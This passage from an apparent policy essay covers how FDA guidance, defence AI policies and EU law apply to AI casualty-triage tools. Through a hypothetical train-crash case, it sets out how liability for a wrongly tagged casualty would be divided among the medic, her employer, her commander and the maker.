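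| Lets the professional independently review the basis for the advice | Fails, because she has too little time | Depends on whether the decision is time-critical |

The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre is therefore a device (FDA, 2026). Software that uses repeated readings also fails the first criterion, because the FDA counts them as a pattern. The Army's bleeding-risk app, APPRAISE-HRI, updates every minute and went through FDA clearance, which is consistent with this position.

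The FDA's 2026 guidance changed little for triage. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved its limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion, used in the 2022 version, to the fourth, but kept the same overall approach and still does not define "time-critical". A maker of emergency department software therefore still cannot tell from the guidance whether a decision due in ten minutes is time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the analysis now extends across both criteria, and many of the FDA's examples fail "Criterion 3 or 4".

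The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This covers a program that chooses a treatment pathway for chronic back pain, but not one that does so for acute back pain after an injury, which is much closer to disaster triage.

The exclusion is also limited to advice for health professionals, whom the FDA defines as people with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care. A triage app for police officers without such a qualification would not meet the third criterion, even if it explained its advice clearly.

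Device status lets the FDA require evidence that a product is safe and works, but it does not ban the product. The agency assumes that a hurried clinician may be unable to check the software, which is more realistic than expecting her to catch its errors. But the guidance does not specify how many medics an ambulance service needs or how long each should have for a review.

### Defence policies and the limits of weapons rules

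The best-known US policy on military autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a triage robot, even though the robot's mistakes can also kill. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, but this hardly affects a robot with no weapon. If an armed drone also searched for casualties, the directive would govern its use of force but not its triage.

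The US Department of War's summary of the directive also refers to the department's AI Ethical Principles. The Pentagon adopted these in 2020 for both combat and non-combat functions, so they cover medical AI. But they are general and do not specify which triage decisions need a person. For a tool such as APPRAISE-HRI, FDA review is a more specific check than anything in the weapons directive.

British policy is broader. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to defence projects that include AI "regardless of the application domain". The ministry calls it its principal framework for adopting AI safely. *The UK's AI Principles* describes the ministry's ethical principles as applying "from battlespace to back office". A triage program for British medics falls within this policy.

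JSP 936 is based on "meaningful human control", which people exercise by being involved in ways that suit the context. It makes a named person in each major defence organisation responsible for ensuring that staff who work with AI are suitably qualified and experienced. But the ministry gives no list of acceptable systems, and it describes much of the policy as an "ideal end state" because the supporting tools are still being developed. Medical commanders would have to work out for themselves what meaningful control requires when one medic has dozens of casualties.

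NATO's principles for AI in defence require "clear human responsibility", as The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes in an article on targeting. The phrase does not specify whether the responsible person should be the medic, her commander or someone who approved the system's purchase.

### A casualty dies after a wrong tag

Suppose a robot at a train crash reports no severe bleeding in a woman who is bleeding under her coat, and proposes the triage category "minimal". A medic with 54 proposals to review accepts this one after six seconds. The woman dies half an hour later. Authorities could fine an organisation that had broken the AI Act, but the duties described above do not determine who owes her family compensation. That depends mainly on national law, so what follows is a general outline.

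In a negligence claim, a court usually asks whether the medic acted as a reasonably competent medic would have in the same circumstances. If she had not reached the woman and nothing on the screen suggested bleeding, accepting the tag may have been reasonable. The case against her would be much stronger if she had knelt beside the woman, seen blood and left the tag unchanged.

The medic's employer often has to pay for its staff's negligence, and it may also have been negligent itself, for example by giving her far too many reviews or never training her to catch the robot's mistakes. If medics had already corrected several tags because of hidden bleeding and the commander still left automatic tagging on, that choice would have contributed to the woman's death.

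The maker's responsibility depends partly on what it knew and disclosed. Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions that give the system's expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Suppose tests showed that the camera missed blood under thick clothing. If the maker left this out of the instructions, the service had no warning. If the maker included it and the service used the robot on a winter night without further checks, more of the responsibility moves to the service.

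The family may not have to prove that the maker was careless. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects. The family would still have to show that the program was defective, and a court might not treat every wrong tag as a defect.

They would usually also have to show that the mistake caused the death. Suppose immediate surgery would have given the woman a 40% chance of survival. A court that asks whether treatment would probably have saved her could reject the claim, even if the medic, the service and the maker had all made mistakes.

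Under the AI Act, a death is a "serious incident" if the system led to it, even indirectly. Once the service identifies one, it must immediately inform the maker and then the authorities. After a disaster with many deaths, the service may not realise that a tag contributed to one of them. It could find such cases by checking the logs for everyone who died with a low-priority tag.

The outcome would be different for a soldier. The AI Act would not apply to a purely military system, and in the United States the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* generally prevents families from suing the government over deaths in the course of military service, so an internal inquiry would be more likely. An honest mistake about bleeding would not in itself breach the Geneva Convention's rule on treatment priority, but a commander who set the machine to favour his own unit over more urgent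 cases could be responsible for a breach.

### Blame without control

Critics object that nominal oversight can put the blame on a medic for an error she had no real chance to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the overseer absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

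The argument starts from the principle that people deserve blame only for what they could have controlled. A medic who has six seconds and cannot see the casualty has very little control over whether a tag is right. But the log records her approval, and an inquiry can easily stop there. If it does, the maker has less reason to improve the camera and the service has less reason to hire another reviewer, so the same error is likely to happen again.

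Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care in the circumstances, so a court should not expect a medic at a crowded scene to examine people as thoroughly as a doctor in a quiet clinic. This is a good argument against the claim that she would automatically be liable. But an investigation can damage her career before anyone clears her, and fear of one may change how she works. Clinicians in the trauma experiment worried about legal trouble if they ignored the machine's advice.

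Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on makers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. An employer that assigned oversight to an untrained or unsupported medic would itself breach the Act. This gives the medic a useful defence, although its strength depends on whether regulators and courts read "support" as including time.

A third reply is that someone at the scene has to remain answerable, or medics might stop checking the machine's proposals at all. This is persuasive when checking is possible. If the machine proposes the expectant category for four people and the medic has a minute for each, it is fair to ask her to justify her decisions. The argument is much less persuasive for the other 50 proposals if she has six seconds for each, because the threat of blame cannot give her more time or help her see an injury hidden under a coat.

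*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes paying patients harmed in AI-assisted care without requiring them to prove who was at fault. The woman's family could receive compensation without showing that the medic was careless. A separate inquiry would still be needed to find out why the robot missed the bleeding, since compensation alone would not correct the problem.

It would be fair to hold the medic responsible for warning signs she could see and had time to act on. The employer would answer for the workload and training, the commander for keeping the system running after signs of failure, and the maker for defects and undisclosed limits. To divide responsibility this way, investigators would need a log of the medic's approval, how many proposals were waiting, and how long she had for each.
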